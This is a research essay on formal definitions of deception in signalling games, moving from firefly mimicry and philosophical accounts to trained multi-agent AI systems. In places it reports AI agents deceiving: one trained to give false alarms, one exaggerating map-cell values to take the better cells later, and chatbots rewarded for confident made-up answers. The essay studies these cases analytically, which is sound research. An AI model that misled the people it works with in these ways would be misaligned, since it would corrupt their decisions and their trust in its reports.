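When a sender misuses a signal, a receiver that knew who was sending would give the true state a higher probability and some false state a lower one. McWhirter counts misuse as deception only if it also benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

The firefly meets both conditions even after the males adapt. A flash from the population has a 0.25 probability of coming from a *Photuris* and a 0.75 probability of coming from a *Photinus*. If the flash were known to come from a *Photuris*, those probabilities would be 1 and 0.

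An honest *Photinus* female also meets both conditions. If the male knew who she was, her flash would give the true state a probability of 1 rather than 0.75. Misuse therefore covers any sender whose signals are more informative than average, which is Birch's main objection to it. Fallis and Lewis give an example with three equally likely states, where M1 from the population changes the probabilities to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). One unusual sender uses M1 only in the first two states. When it sends M1 in the first state, it misuses the signal, because knowing the sender would raise the probability of that state from 2/5 to 1/2. Yet the receiver, who doesn't know the sender, is still better informed than before. Identifying deception must therefore depend mostly on the benefit and harm conditions.

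The mixed protocol in the running example raises a different problem. If every female swaps her signals 2/9 of the time, each follows the average rule and none misuses a signal, even though M1 from an amphibious female misleads the male. If instead 2/9 of the females always swap and the others never do, an amphibious swapper who sends M1 misuses it. It seems odd that only the second population should contain deception, since the male receives the same signals at the same rates in both and everyone earns the same payoffs.

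McWhirter's dissertation, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, applies the definition to begging chicks and to bluffing stomatopods, which are marine crustaceans. It also shows that the definition allows universal deception at equilibrium. This is possible because every sender can depart from the average in its own way, as both kinds of firefly do.

A single sender and receiver trained together have no wider population. Treating the sender as a population of one makes the two sides of each inequality equal, so misuse is impossible. An experimenter could supply a population by training several senders with one receiver that cannot tell them apart. The experimenter could also freeze the receiver and continue training the sender, perhaps with a different reward. The sender's old rule then provides the common usage, and the receiver is in the same position as a *Photinus* male when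 the mimicry began.

This makes the result depend on when the experimenter froze the receiver. It also doesn't distinguish deception from error. A sender's rule can drift for reasons unrelated to its reward, and the frozen receiver will misread the new signals just as it would if the sender had learned to exploit it.

### Uses that would destroy the arrangement

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes maintaining uses of a signal, which help keep the sender's and receiver's behaviour stable, from non-maintaining uses, which would undermine that stability if they became more common. He counts non-maintaining uses as deceptive. One of his examples is a male vervet monkey that gives false alarms to interfere with a rival's arrival. If too many alarms were false, the other monkeys would stop responding.

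The firefly fits this well. Suppose a male gains 1 from mating and loses 2 from approaching a *Photuris*. If 75 per cent of flashes come from mates and 25 per cent from *Photuris*, he gains an average of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 by approaching. If more than a third came from *Photuris*, he would lose more than he gained on average, and males would do better to ignore the flash.

Fallis and Lewis turn the idea into a test. Take a signal and a state, and increase the probability that the sender uses the signal in that state. If at some point the receiver would do better to change his response, the use is non-maintaining. They then apply the test to an amphibious female in the mixed protocol:

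| Signal from an amphibious female | Effect on the male's accuracy | If she used it more often | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Misleads him | The beach stays his best choice, even if she always uses it | Maintaining |
| M2 | Informs him | The water becomes his best choice once she uses it more than 8/9 of the time | Non-maintaining |

The test misclassifies both signals. M2 is non-maintaining because it is too informative. If amphibious females used it more reliably, the male would take them to the water, where their payoff is 2 instead of 10. Honest use of a signal can therefore threaten an arrangement that relies on the receiver's uncertainty.

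One might blame the test rather than Godfrey-Smith's idea. The test varies how often the sender uses a signal in a given state, but in the firefly example every *Photuris* already flashes whenever she is present, so her use can become more common only if there are more *Photuris*. If we vary the frequency of the states instead, the pooled M1 also becomes non-maintaining, because the male would switch to the water if amphibious females became more than four times as common as terrestrial ones. Yet Godfrey-Smith doesn't think the pooled M1 is deceptive. He could reply that too many terrestrial females would destabilize the pooled M1 just as much, whereas extra *Photinus* females would only make the flash more trustworthy.

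Unlike the misuse test, this test works for a single trained pair. The experimenter can calculate how the receiver's best response changes with the sender's rule, or alter the rule and retrain the receiver. Observing a frozen receiver is not enough, because its response stays the same however bad that response becomes under the new rule.

### What the signal would mean if every state had its own

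In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch tries to explain how a signal could be false. Skyrms takes a signal's propositional content, the part that can be true or false, to be the list of states that the signal doesn't rule out. But a signal rules out a state only if the sender never uses it in that state, so it can never be false.

Birch's solution is to define a signal's content as the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the senders' actual behaviour. At a separating equilibrium, each state has its own signal. If the game has no such equilibrium, Birch uses the one that the smallest change in the game's payoffs would create.

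He illustrates this with the Philip Sidney game, named after an Elizabethan poet who is said to have given his water to another wounded soldier. A sender is either needy or healthy and can signal at some loss to itself. A related donor then decides whether to give the sender water. Suppose the water is worth 1 to a needy sender and 0.6 to a healthy one, the donor loses 0.4 by giving it, and each agent counts the other's gains and losses at half their value. The donor should then give water to a needy sender (half of 1 is more than 0.4) but not to a healthy one (half of 0.6 is less).

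If a quarter of senders are needy and a signal costs 0.1, the game has an equilibrium in which needy senders always signal, healthy ones signal a third of the time, and the donor responds to a quarter of the signals. Half of all signals then come from healthy senders, and on Skyrms's account none of them is false. If signalling cost 0.4 instead, a healthy sender would gain nothing from it even if the donor always gave water, so there would be a separating equilibrium in which only needy senders signalled. Birch therefore takes the signal to mean "needy" in the original game too, which makes it false when healthy senders use it.

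His rule also gives a sensible result for the mixed protocol. The running example has a separating equilibrium in which each type of female sends a different signal. No female can do better by changing her signal, because the male never responds by going to the beach. In the version of this equilibrium nearest to the mixed protocol, only terrestrial females send M1, so M1 is false when an amphibious female sends it in the mixed protocol.

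The pooled protocol is a harder case. If a third signal is available, either the terrestrial or the amphibious females could adopt it, and the two changes to the sender's rule are equally small, so M1 has no definite content, although "terrestrial or amphibious" seems the obvious reading. Birch discusses a larger version of this problem, with 100 states and 99 signals, where 98 signals each indicate one state and the last covers the other two. He thinks it would be too strict to say that none of these signals has any content.

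Skyrms and Barrett give the strongest counterexample. Two agents with the same interests face three equally likely states. The sender uses signal 1 in the first two states. In the third, it uses signal 3 in 99 per cent of cases and signal 2 in the rest, and the receiver responds correctly to both. The nearest separating equilibrium assigns signal 2 to the second state. On Birch's account, signal 2 therefore means the second state, but the sender only uses it in the third, so every use is false. Learning with three states sometimes ends in protocols of this kind, so signals between trained agents could count as false under this rule even when the agents' interests do not conflict.

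Skyrms and Barrett instead take a signal's content from the contexts where sender and receiver have the same interests. A *Photinus* female and a *Photinus* male both gain if he approaches, so the flash means that a receptive *Photinus* female is there. "Wolf" would still mean wolf even if most cries were false. This is useful because most alarm calls are false in some species. But the rule gives no content to a signal that agents never use in a context of shared interest. In the running example, the two agents agree fully about the acts only when the female is aquatic, and aquatic females never send M1, so the rule gives M1 no content.

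This rule is fairly easy to apply to trained agents, because the experimenter sets the rewards, knows where they coincide, and can deliberately include a stage of training where they do. In a simulation by Skyrms and Barrett, a sender and receiver first learned alarm signals with a shared reward. The sender was then given a second module that could replace its usual signal with the predator signal, and was rewarded for scaring the receiver away from food. It typically learned to give the alarm when there was no predator. Because the first stage had already established what the alarm meant, we can call these alarms false without asking what the sender intended.

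Birch admits that his rule depends on how one divides the world into states, a difficulty he calls the partition problem. Vervets sometimes give their leopard alarm when they see a cheetah. The alarm is false if leopards and cheetahs are separate states, but true if the relevant state is "large cat". The division also affects accuracy scores. If one groups the male firefly's possibilities by what he should do, there is a 15 per cent chance that he should approach and an 85 per cent chance that he should stay away. A flash from a *Photuris* lowers the chance that he should stay away to 25 per cent, so by this division it misleads him even after he has adapted.

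That would rescue the firefly case, but it would also change the result for the pooled M1. The male should take both amphibious and aquatic females to the water, and M1 lowers their combined probability from 2/3 to 1/2. M1 would therefore mislead him when an amphibious female sends it, even though it only rules out the false possibility that she is aquatic. Anyone testing trained agents should fix the list of states before looking at the agents' signals.

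### Mimicry and the receiver's mistake

In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis (2021) changed their position on the firefly. They still say that the receiver learns something true, that he is dealing with either a genuine signaller or a mimic, but on their new account of propositional content the mimicry also misleads him. They also argue that earlier accounts of content and deception misclassify some signals. For trained agents, this means that a gain in accuracy would no longer be enough to rule out deception. One would also have to show that the signal's content was true.

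*Deception as mimicry* (2024), by Artiga and Paternotte, defines deception as a kind of mimicry and locates the falsehood in the receiver rather than in the signal. A trait deceives if its function is to cause, by partially copying some model, the same representational state in the receiver as the model would, but with false content. A representational state is any internal state that can be accurate or inaccurate about the world, so it need not be a belief. The *Photuris* flash qualifies because its function is to put the male in the state that a *Photinus* flash would cause.

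Mimicry need not be deceptive on this account. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad, so a bird that has tried one learns to avoid both. Their resemblance conceals which species the bird is looking at, but its function isn't to make the bird represent anything false. Artiga and Paternotte class this as hiding the truth. The pooled M1 seems similar, since it conceals which of two types the female is.

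Because the definition places the falsehood in the receiver, a true signal can also deceive. Suppose you don't trust me, and I tell you truthfully that a road is dangerous so that you will think it's safe. Any definition that requires a false signal misses this double bluff. Artiga and Paternotte think game-theoretic accounts tend to go wrong because their models contain states, signals, acts and payoffs, but usually nothing about how the receiver represents the world.

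That makes the definition difficult to apply to simple agents. Bacteria, for example, communicate but may have no representational states. Artiga and Paternotte reply that bacteria can be deceived if they have some minimal form of cognition, and that otherwise the apparent cases only resemble deception. The same reply would apply to a receiver made of urns. But it would be strange if replacing the urns with a neural network turned the same exchange of signals into deception.

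For a network, one would have to find an internal state and show what it represents. Artiga and Paternotte leave the theory of representation open, but mention one possibility: a state represents C if some mechanism in the receiver has the function of producing that state when C is the case. Training could provide such functions. They describe representations evolving first and deception exploiting them later, and warn that matters are more complicated when the two evolve together. The second case applies to agents that learn their signals from scratch under conflicting rewards.

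Birch's later definition relies on neither false content nor representation. A sender deceives by exploiting a response that benefits the receiver in another type of situation, when the receiver responds that way only because the signal makes that situation more likely. The male firefly approaches because the flash makes a mate more likely, and approaching a mate would benefit him. Researchers can check this for trained agents using only the protocol and the payoffs. But under this definition, the pooled M1 from an amphibious female may also be deceptive. Going to the beach would benefit the male if she were terrestrial, and he goes there partly because M1 has made that more likely.

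### Agents that succeed with mismatched meanings

Trained agents can use signals inconsistently even when their interests don't conflict. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, pairs of agents took turns as sender and receiver in a game with two states, two acts and a shared reward. The sender never saw the receiver's act. After 10,000 rounds, the pairs were earning the maximum reward. Yet averaged over 1,000 runs, a sender that received its own signal would have chosen the same act as its partner only 49 per cent of the time. In about 40 per cent of runs, senders would nearly always have chosen the same act as their partners, and in another 40 per cent they almost never would have.

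This can happen because each agent learns to send and to receive separately. Suppose agent A sends signal 1 when the state is red, while agent B sends signal 2 for the same state. Each agent can learn to respond correctly to its partner's signal without being able to interpret its own, and this mismatch does not lower their reward.

A third agent does expose the mismatch. When one joined the established pairs, the average reward was still only 0.80 after another 10,000 rounds. Each agent responds to a signal in the same way whoever sends it, so the newcomer can't respond correctly to signal 1 from both A and B if they use it for opposite states. When three agents all interacted from the start, the senders' interpretations matched their partners' acts 98 per cent of the time. C must understand both A and B, so A and B have to use the signals in the same way, and the same applies to every other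 pair. Three agents were not enough if two of them never met during training. Rewards were close to the maximum at first, but the average fell to about 0.7 once all three could interact.

By the accuracy test, neither agent in a successful but mismatched pair misleads the other, since the receiver learns from each signal exactly which state has occurred. McWhirter's formula gives a different result if one treats the two agents as a population. They use signal 1 for opposite states, so if they send equally often, red and green each have probability 1/2 given signal 1 from the population, whereas red is certain given signal 1 from A. Every message therefore counts as misuse, although both agents always receive the maximum reward. Only the requirement that the receiver be harmed keeps these messages from counting as deception.

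A researcher could make a similar mistake by inferring what a signal means to an agent from how the agent responds when it receives that signal, then checking the agent's own messages against that meaning. In about 40 per cent of these runs, nearly every message would look false, even though the agents share every reward and so have nothing to gain by deceiving each other.

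## Sender benefit: a gain compared with what

Where agents' rewards do differ, a misleading signal may benefit its sender, and learning then tends to keep the signal in use. This is how sender benefit is supposed to meet the error requirement. But a payoff is a gain only relative to some baseline. Adding 100 to every payoff in a game would change nobody's behaviour, so a positive payoff alone doesn't show that the sender gained.

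An amphibious female who sends M1 in the mixed protocol earns 10. She benefits compared with the 2 she would earn if the male knew her type, but not compared with sending M2, which would also earn her 10.

At least five baselines are possible. Three of them apply to one signal in one state:

- what the sender would earn in that state if the receiver knew the truth
- what the best other signal in use would earn her there
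- what she earns there on average, over all the signals she uses

The other two baselines apply to the protocol as a whole. They compare the sender's average payoff over all states with what she would earn by always disclosing the state, or by staying silent, meaning sending the same signal in every state. Skyrms doesn't name a baseline in his definition, but Fallis and Lewis infer from his examples that he uses the first on the list. They give two games in which that baseline produces the wrong answer.

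### A benefit that does not keep the signal in use

The first is their Game 2, which has two equally likely states. The table has a row for each act, and the sender's payoff again comes first.

| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 12, 10 | 4, 0 |
| **A2** | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **A3** | 12, 6 | 12, 6 |

The sender uses three signals, and the receiver makes his best response to each.

| Signal | Use in S1 | Use in S2 | Receiver's probabilities | Best response | Sender's payoff in S2 |
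|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 2/3, 1/3 | A1 | 4 |
| M2 | 0 | 3/8 | 0, 1 | A2 | 0 |
| M3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | A3 | 12 |

When the sender uses M1 in S2, the probability of the true state falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With only two states, that misleads the receiver by any reasonable measure. The sender earns 4 and the receiver earns 0, whereas if the receiver knew the state, the sender would earn 0 and the receiver 10, so the signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition.

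Fallis and Lewis think sending M1 in S2 could just as well be a mistake. The sender would get 12 from M3 in S2, and M3 misleads nobody, because she uses it equally often in both states. Her average payoff in S2 is 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12, or 4.5. M1's payoff of 4 is below that average, so M1 declines in S2 under the replicator dynamics. Skyrms's baseline explains why she would prefer M1 to M2, but not why she uses M1 at all.

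Comparing whole protocols doesn't settle the matter either. The sender averages 8.25 under this protocol and would average 6 under full disclosure. Silence would give her 12, because a receiver with no information chooses A3. Adopting this protocol would therefore benefit a sender who used to disclose everything but hurt one who used to say nothing. Whether the misleading signal is an accident seems to depend on how the sender came to use it, which Skyrms's test doesn't take into account.

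The decline of M1 also depends on the receiver's responses staying the same. If the sender's use of M3 in S2 rose above 3/8 with no change in S1, the receiver would do better to answer M3 with A2. M3 would then earn the sender nothing, and M1 would be her best signal in S2. A finding that a signal does or doesn't benefit its sender therefore holds only for the receiver's current rule.

In a footnote, Fallis and Lewis give a second protocol for the same game. The sender uses M1 four times out of five in S1 and half the time in S2, and otherwise uses M2. The receiver responds to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A2. M1 still misleads the receiver in S2, where it now earns the sender 4, compared with an average of 2 in that state, so it spreads. But the whole protocol earns the sender only 5.8, slightly less than full disclosure, because in S1 the sender uses M2 one time in five and gets 0 instead of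 12.

### A misleading signal that spreads although disclosure would pay more

Game 3 has three equally likely states, and the sender would like the receiver to know which one has occurred.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 10, 10 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A2** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A3** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 10, 10 |

The sender has only two signals so far, so she cannot give each of the three states its own. Suppose she starts by sending M1 in S1 and M2 in the other two states. The receiver answers M1 with A1 and M2 with A3, so she earns 2 in S2. Sending M1 in S2 would earn her 5, so she begins to send it there too.

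By the time the sender uses M1 in 2/7 of S2 rounds, the receiver's probabilities after M1 are (7/9, 2/9, 0). These are the same as in the mixed protocol, so the signal misleads him when the state is S2. His best responses haven't changed. The sender's average payoff in S2 is 2/7 × 5 + 5/7 × 2, or about 2.9. M1 earns more than that, 5, so it keeps spreading, and Fallis and Lewis count it as deceptive. By Skyrms's test she doesn't benefit, because she would earn 10 if the receiver knew the state.

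The sender cannot get that 10 by choosing a different signal. Neither of her signals leads the receiver to choose A2, and a new signal would mean nothing to him at first, so he would respond with A3 and she would get 2. Full information can be a poor baseline because it may describe an outcome that no available signal would produce.

M1 misleads the receiver only during part of its rise. By the logarithmic rule, it stops misleading him once the sender uses it in more than half of S2 rounds, and by the Brier rule, once she uses it in more than about 73 per cent. It still earns her 5 after that. If she uses it in every S2 round, it means "S1 or S2", and she is withholding information without misleading him.

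The table compares M1 in S2 with each baseline in all four protocols.

| | Game 2, first protocol | Game 2, second protocol | Game 3 | Mixed protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff of M1 in S2** | **4** | **4** | **5** | **10** |
| Receiver knows the state | 0 (gain) | 0 (gain) | 10 (loss) | 2 (gain) |
| Best other signal in use | 12 (loss) | 0 (gain) | 2 (gain) | 10 (equal) |
| Sender's average in S2 | 4.5 (loss) | 2 (gain) | 2.9 (gain) | 10 (equal) |
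| **Payoff of the whole protocol** | **8.25** | **5.8** | **7.6** | **10** |
| Full disclosure | 6 (gain) | 6 (loss) | 10 (loss) | 4.7 (gain) |
| Silence | 12 (loss) | 12 (loss) | 4.7 (gain) | 4 (gain) |

The verdict varies within every column. If sender benefit is meant to explain why a misleading signal stays in use, the best comparison is with the sender's average payoff in that state, since it determines whether selection makes the signal more or less common.

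### The average payoff as a baseline in training

In reinforcement learning, a signal's advantage is its payoff minus the sender's average payoff in that state. M1's advantage is −0.5 in the first protocol for Game 2 and about +2.1 in Game 3. A short derivation shows that the sign matters for training as it does for selection.

In each state, a softmax policy gives every signal m a score y(m) and converts the scores into probabilities:

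π(m) = exp(y(m)) / Σ exp(y(k)),

where the sum runs over all the signals k. If signal k earns u(k) given the receiver's current responses, the sender's average payoff in that state is V = Σ π(k) u(k). Training adjusts each score in proportion to its effect on V. A small increase in y(m) raises π(m) at the rate π(m)(1 − π(m)) and lowers the probability of each other signal k at the rate π(m)π(k). Putting these together gives

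dV/dy(m) = π(m) u(m) − π(m) Σ π(k) u(k) = π(m) [u(m) − V].

The term in brackets is the advantage. Since π(m) is always positive, the expected update raises the signal's score when the advantage is positive and lowers it when negative.

The replicator equation has the same right-hand side, but its left-hand side is the rate of change of the signal's probability rather than its score. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) worked out what difference this makes in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. Applying their formula to S2 in the first protocol for Game 2 gives the following initial rates.

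| Signal | Probability | Advantage | Change in score (softmax) or in probability (replicator) | Change in probability (softmax) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3/8 | −0.5 | −0.19 | +0.02 |
| M2 | 3/8 | −4.5 | −1.69 | −0.54 |
| M3 | 1/4 | +7.5 | +1.88 | +0.53 |

M1's score falls, but its probability rises slightly at first because M2's score falls much faster. The rise ends almost immediately, when M3's share has gone from 25 to about 26 per cent. A signal's advantage or score is still a better guide to whether training is reinforcing it than its probability, which also depends on the other signals' scores.

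If the receiver's responses stay fixed, M1 eventually disappears from S2. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that under softmax training with fixed rewards, the probability of every option that earns less than the best one goes to zero. So comparing a signal's payoff with the sender's average shows whether the signal is becoming more or less common now, while comparing it with the best other signal's payoff shows whether it will last. These comparisons can give different answers. If M3 were half as common in both states, with M2 making up the difference in S2 and M1 in S1, the sender's average in S2 would be 3, and M1 would become more common for a while before M3 displaced it.

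The factor π(m) also makes training slow to pick up rare signals. Hennes and colleagues showed this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by making the same choice as the other. The opponent played heads for the first 40 per cent of rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, a softmax learner had almost stopped playing tails, and it was slow to start again. Adding a useless third option made its losses much worse. A learner that followed the replicator equation would adapt faster, and they got a neural network to do so by removing the factor from the update. If an ordinary softmax sender isn't using a misleading signal after a short training run, that is weak evidence that the signal wouldn't benefit the sender.

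The derivation assumes that each state has its own scores. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so an update made in one state can change behaviour in another. Barzdukas and colleagues showed this with a small language model that answered as "Alice" or "Bob" about equally often. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40 per cent to zero, although the two sets differed only in their labels. They had built the model to behave this way, but a sender's network could carry a signal over from a state where it earns reward to one where it misleads the receiver and earns none. The misleading signal would be an accident, even though reward caused it. Detecting it requires calculating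 the advantage in the state where the signal misleads.

### Why advantage is no help at equilibrium

At an equilibrium, all the signals a sender uses in a given state give her the same payoff, since otherwise she could do better by using the better one more often. That payoff is also her average in that state, so each signal has an advantage of zero. In the mixed protocol, for example, M1 and M2 both give an amphibious female a payoff of 10. By the average-payoff test, then, no misleading signal at an equilibrium benefits its sender, however high her payoff is.

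Fallis and Lewis still count M1 as deceptive there, arguing that being part of an equilibrium is a very good explanation of why a behaviour persists. The sender also earns 10 in every state, the most the game offers, so she loses nothing by adopting this protocol, whatever she did before.

They consider the objection that the pooled protocol is also an equilibrium and earns her the same 10 without misleading anyone. They answer that many of the game's equilibria do involve misleading signals. Suppose the sender uses M1 with probability x in S1 and y in S2, and M2 otherwise, with both x and y between 1/5 and 4/5. The male then goes to the beach after either signal, and M1 misleads him about an amphibious female whenever x is more than twice y.

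This shows that misleading equilibria are common in the game, but it doesn't really answer the objection. The sender earns 10 because the male can't tell the two types apart well enough to leave the beach, and he is even less able to tell them apart under the pooled protocol. A stricter baseline would be the best protocol with no misleading signals. Compared with that baseline, the misleading signals in the mixed protocol earn her nothing.

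Zero advantage also doesn't guarantee that a signal keeps its share under softmax training. A softmax policy gives every signal a positive probability, so an amphibious female will occasionally send M3 and earn 2. Her average is then slightly below 10, which gives M1 and M2 the same small positive advantage. But the update multiplies advantage by probability, so M2, which she uses 7/9 of the time, gains more than M1. Training would therefore slowly favour M2, the more informative signal. Barzdukas and colleagues proved more generally that, among equally good options, the more common one increases its lead. The replicator dynamics would leave the ratio between M1 and M2 unchanged.

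### When the misleading itself pays

Misleading signals can pass the stricter test. In the standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion*, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while the prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 for any conviction. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3.

If the prosecutor says nothing, the judge acquits everyone, and the prosecutor earns 0. Full disclosure earns 0.3. The prosecutor does better with a rule that always sends the signal "guilty" for guilty defendants and sends it 3/7 of the time for innocent ones. The judge then sees "guilty" in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the prosecutor earns 0.6.

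When the defendant is innocent, "guilty" misleads the judge by raising the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5. With two states, any signal that is more likely in one state misleads when the sender uses it in the other. A prosecutor who never misled the judge could therefore only disclose the truth or send signals that carry no information, and the conviction rate would be at most 0.3, half the rate the prosecutor can achieve by misleading the judge.

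However, the prosecutor has to choose the rule in advance and keep to it. When the defendant is innocent, the prosecutor earns 1 by saying "guilty" and 0 otherwise, so "guilty" has an advantage of 4/7. Training against a judge with fixed responses would therefore make it more common. If the prosecutor said "guilty" for more than 3/7 of innocent defendants, fewer than half of the defendants called guilty would be guilty. A judge who noticed would acquit them all, and the prosecutor would earn nothing. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* that a long interaction can replace a formal commitment, because each agent comes to know the other's strategy. That seems right only if the sender's learning takes account of how the receiver will react. The ordinary gradient doesn't, since it treats u(k) as fixed.

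*Truth and Deception* contains a similar conflict between the payoff from a signal and the payoff from a protocol, in a model where untrue reports reduce the sender's payoff, so this isn't cheap talk. The sender wants the receiver's estimate of some quantity to be high, but any exaggeration reduces her payoff by c/2 times its square. If we leave out the model's separate penalty for deception and assume the receiver raises his estimate by 0.5 for each extra unit reported, the sender's best exaggeration is 0.5/c, or 0.5 if c is 1. A single honest report would avoid a payoff reduction of 0.125 but lower the receiver's estimate by 0.25, because he would still correct for the usual exaggeration. Exaggerating therefore gains her 0.125 compared with honesty in that round.

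Each exaggeration benefits the sender compared with an honest report, but over the whole protocol she does worse than a sender whom everyone expects to be honest. The receiver's correction makes his estimate right on average, so she loses 0.125 to the penalty each time and gains nothing. If the penalty rate c doubled, the exaggeration would shrink to 0.25 and her loss to 0.0625, so she would be better off.

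### The usual definition in multi-agent learning

Papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning often define deception as a "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", a definition Bond and Robinson proposed in a 1988 article on the evolution of deception. It is convenient for software agents because it doesn't require intention, but it doesn't include a baseline for the benefit. In an evolutionary setting, the natural reading is that the communicator leaves more offspring than its rivals do, which would make the baseline the population's average. "Tends to" also suggests an average over many uses, so a lie that fails on one occasion can still count as deception.

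In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) apply the definition to robots and come closest to supplying a baseline. In their example, a robot hides from enemy soldiers in one of three corridors and leaves muddy tracks leading to another. They compare the situation the false tracks suggest with a "true matrix" of the outcomes that would have followed without the false communication, so their baseline is silence in a single round.

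Suppose the robot gains 10 if it stays hidden and loses 10 if a soldier finds it. With no tracks, a soldier who picked a corridor at random would find it a third of the time, so the robot's expected gain would be about 3.3. With false tracks that the soldier believed, it would gain 10, and with honest tracks it would lose 10. False tracks are better for the robot than either no tracks or honest tracks, so the choice of baseline doesn't change the verdict here, though it does in Game 2.

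Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, quotes the same definition in a review of agents that can reward one another. He then suggests that deception in this setting means establishing a cooperative equilibrium that lowers the population's total welfare, and Li and colleagues repeat the suggestion. This replaces the sender's gain with the group's loss as the condition for deception. The mixed protocol in the running example gives the two agents a combined average of 18.7, the highest total possible in that game, compared with 14.7 under full disclosure. The protocol therefore can't be deceptive by the total-welfare criterion, even though it misleads the male and gives the female more than twice the payoff she would get under disclosure.

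A newer definition, from the survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), also gives no baseline for the gain. It requires that the receiver's action bring the signaller an "actual or potential utility gain", which may be short-term or long-term, direct or indirect. The survey uses this requirement to separate deception from hallucination, where a model produces false content without gaining from anyone's response, but the two are hard to tell apart without a baseline. If a chatbot's training rewards user approval, a confident made-up answer may be rewarded more than "I don't know" and less than a correct answer. Whether the chatbot gains depends on which of these it could have given instead.

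Experimenters can measure some baselines directly. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, describes a method that silences an agent's channel and measures how much the other agents' behaviour changes. Recording the sender's reward with and without the channel would also test whether the sender benefits. But a receiver that has always had messages may respond strangely when they stop. To measure the payoff of silence as a protocol, such as the 12 in Game 2, experimenters would need to train a new pair without a channel.

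*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first trained a cooperative team, then trained one self-interested agent while the others' policies stayed fixed, tracking its reward separately from the team's. A rise in that agent's reward during the second stage shows that it gained by changing its behaviour, but some of the gain may come from its actions rather than its messages. To isolate the effect of the messages, one would have to compare the agent's reward when it sends its new messages with its reward when it sends its old ones, keeping its new way of acting in both cases.

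### Whose reward counts

In biology, a signal can spread even though it harms the individual that sends it. Artiga and Paternotte describe imaginary cases in which a deceptive animal lowers its own fitness but helps its relatives survive. Fallis and Lewis say the sender benefits in these cases, because its genes do. If a false alarm lowers the caller's fitness by 1 and raises that of each of three siblings by 1, and a sibling's gain counts for half, the net benefit is 0.5.

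For trained agents, the counterpart of the genes is the reward that the experimenter chooses and training increases, regardless of which agent collects the payoff in the game. In fully cooperative settings, as Chelărescu notes, all agents usually receive the same reward, so a gain for the sender is also a gain for the receiver. In many experiments, rewards are somewhere between fully shared and fully separate.

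*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one example. Agent 1 knows the value of every cell on a map and reports values to Agent 2, which chooses first and cannot check the reports. The agents have incentives to pursue both joint performance and individual advantage. Agent 1 often exaggerated the value of poorer cells, Agent 2 chose them, and Agent 1 later took the better ones.

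A reward for joint performance may do little to discourage misreporting. If the last two cells are worth 10 and 4 and each agent takes one, the total is 14 regardless of who takes which, so Agent 1 can gain 6 by misreporting without lowering the total. Suppose instead that Agent 1 still gained 6 but the total fell by 3, and that its reward was its own score plus w times the total. Misreporting would then increase its reward only if w was less than 2.

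Wagner and Arkin argue that a false communication implies a conflict of interest, because agents with matching interests could expect a true communication to serve them both. This follows only if a true communication is available. Suppose both agents in Game 3 received the sum of the two payoffs, so that their interests were identical. The receiver's best responses would not change. In S2, M1 would give each agent 5 and M2 would give each 4, so M1 would still have a positive advantage and would still spread. M1 would also still mislead the receiver, but he would have no reason to object, because there are only two signals for three states and M1 is the better of the two for him as well.

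## Receiver cost: whether it is needed and how to measure it

Skyrms counts a misleading signal as deceptive only if it benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Like the sender's gain, the receiver's loss depends on the baseline it is measured against. It also depends on whether one looks at a single use of the signal or at its average effect.

### What the male loses

The table gives the male's payoffs in the running example. If he ignored all signals, he would always go to the water.

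| | Terrestrial (S1) | Amphibious (S2) | Aquatic (S3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or mixed protocol | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8.7 |
| Full information | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignoring all signals | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |

On average, the signals leave him 1.3 worse off than he would be with full information, but 2 better off than if he ignored them. With an amphibious female, M1 leaves him 2 worse off by either baseline, because he would have gone to the water in both cases. With a terrestrial female, M1 leaves him 2 worse off than he would be with full information, but 8 better off than if he ignored it.

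The pooled protocol can also serve as a baseline. The male does no worse under the mixed protocol than under the pooled one, because he makes the same choices in both. Only the mixed protocol misleads him, so being misled accounts for none of the 2 points he loses with an amphibious female.

One can also average over all the occasions on which the sender uses a signal. After M1 in the mixed protocol, the beach is worth 8 to the male and the water 2.2, so responding to M1 gains him 5.8 on average. Responding to M2 gains him 0.2, and M3 makes no difference. It is no coincidence that none of these figures is negative. Let a0 be the act a receiver would choose without a signal, a(m) its best response to signal m, and u(s, a) its payoff from act a in state s. Then

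Σ P(s | m) u(s, a(m)) ≥ Σ P(s | m) u(s, a0),

because a0 is still available after the signal arrives. A receiver that has learned the sender's rule therefore never loses on average by responding to a signal. If deception required an average loss compared with ignoring the signal, nobody could deceive such a receiver.

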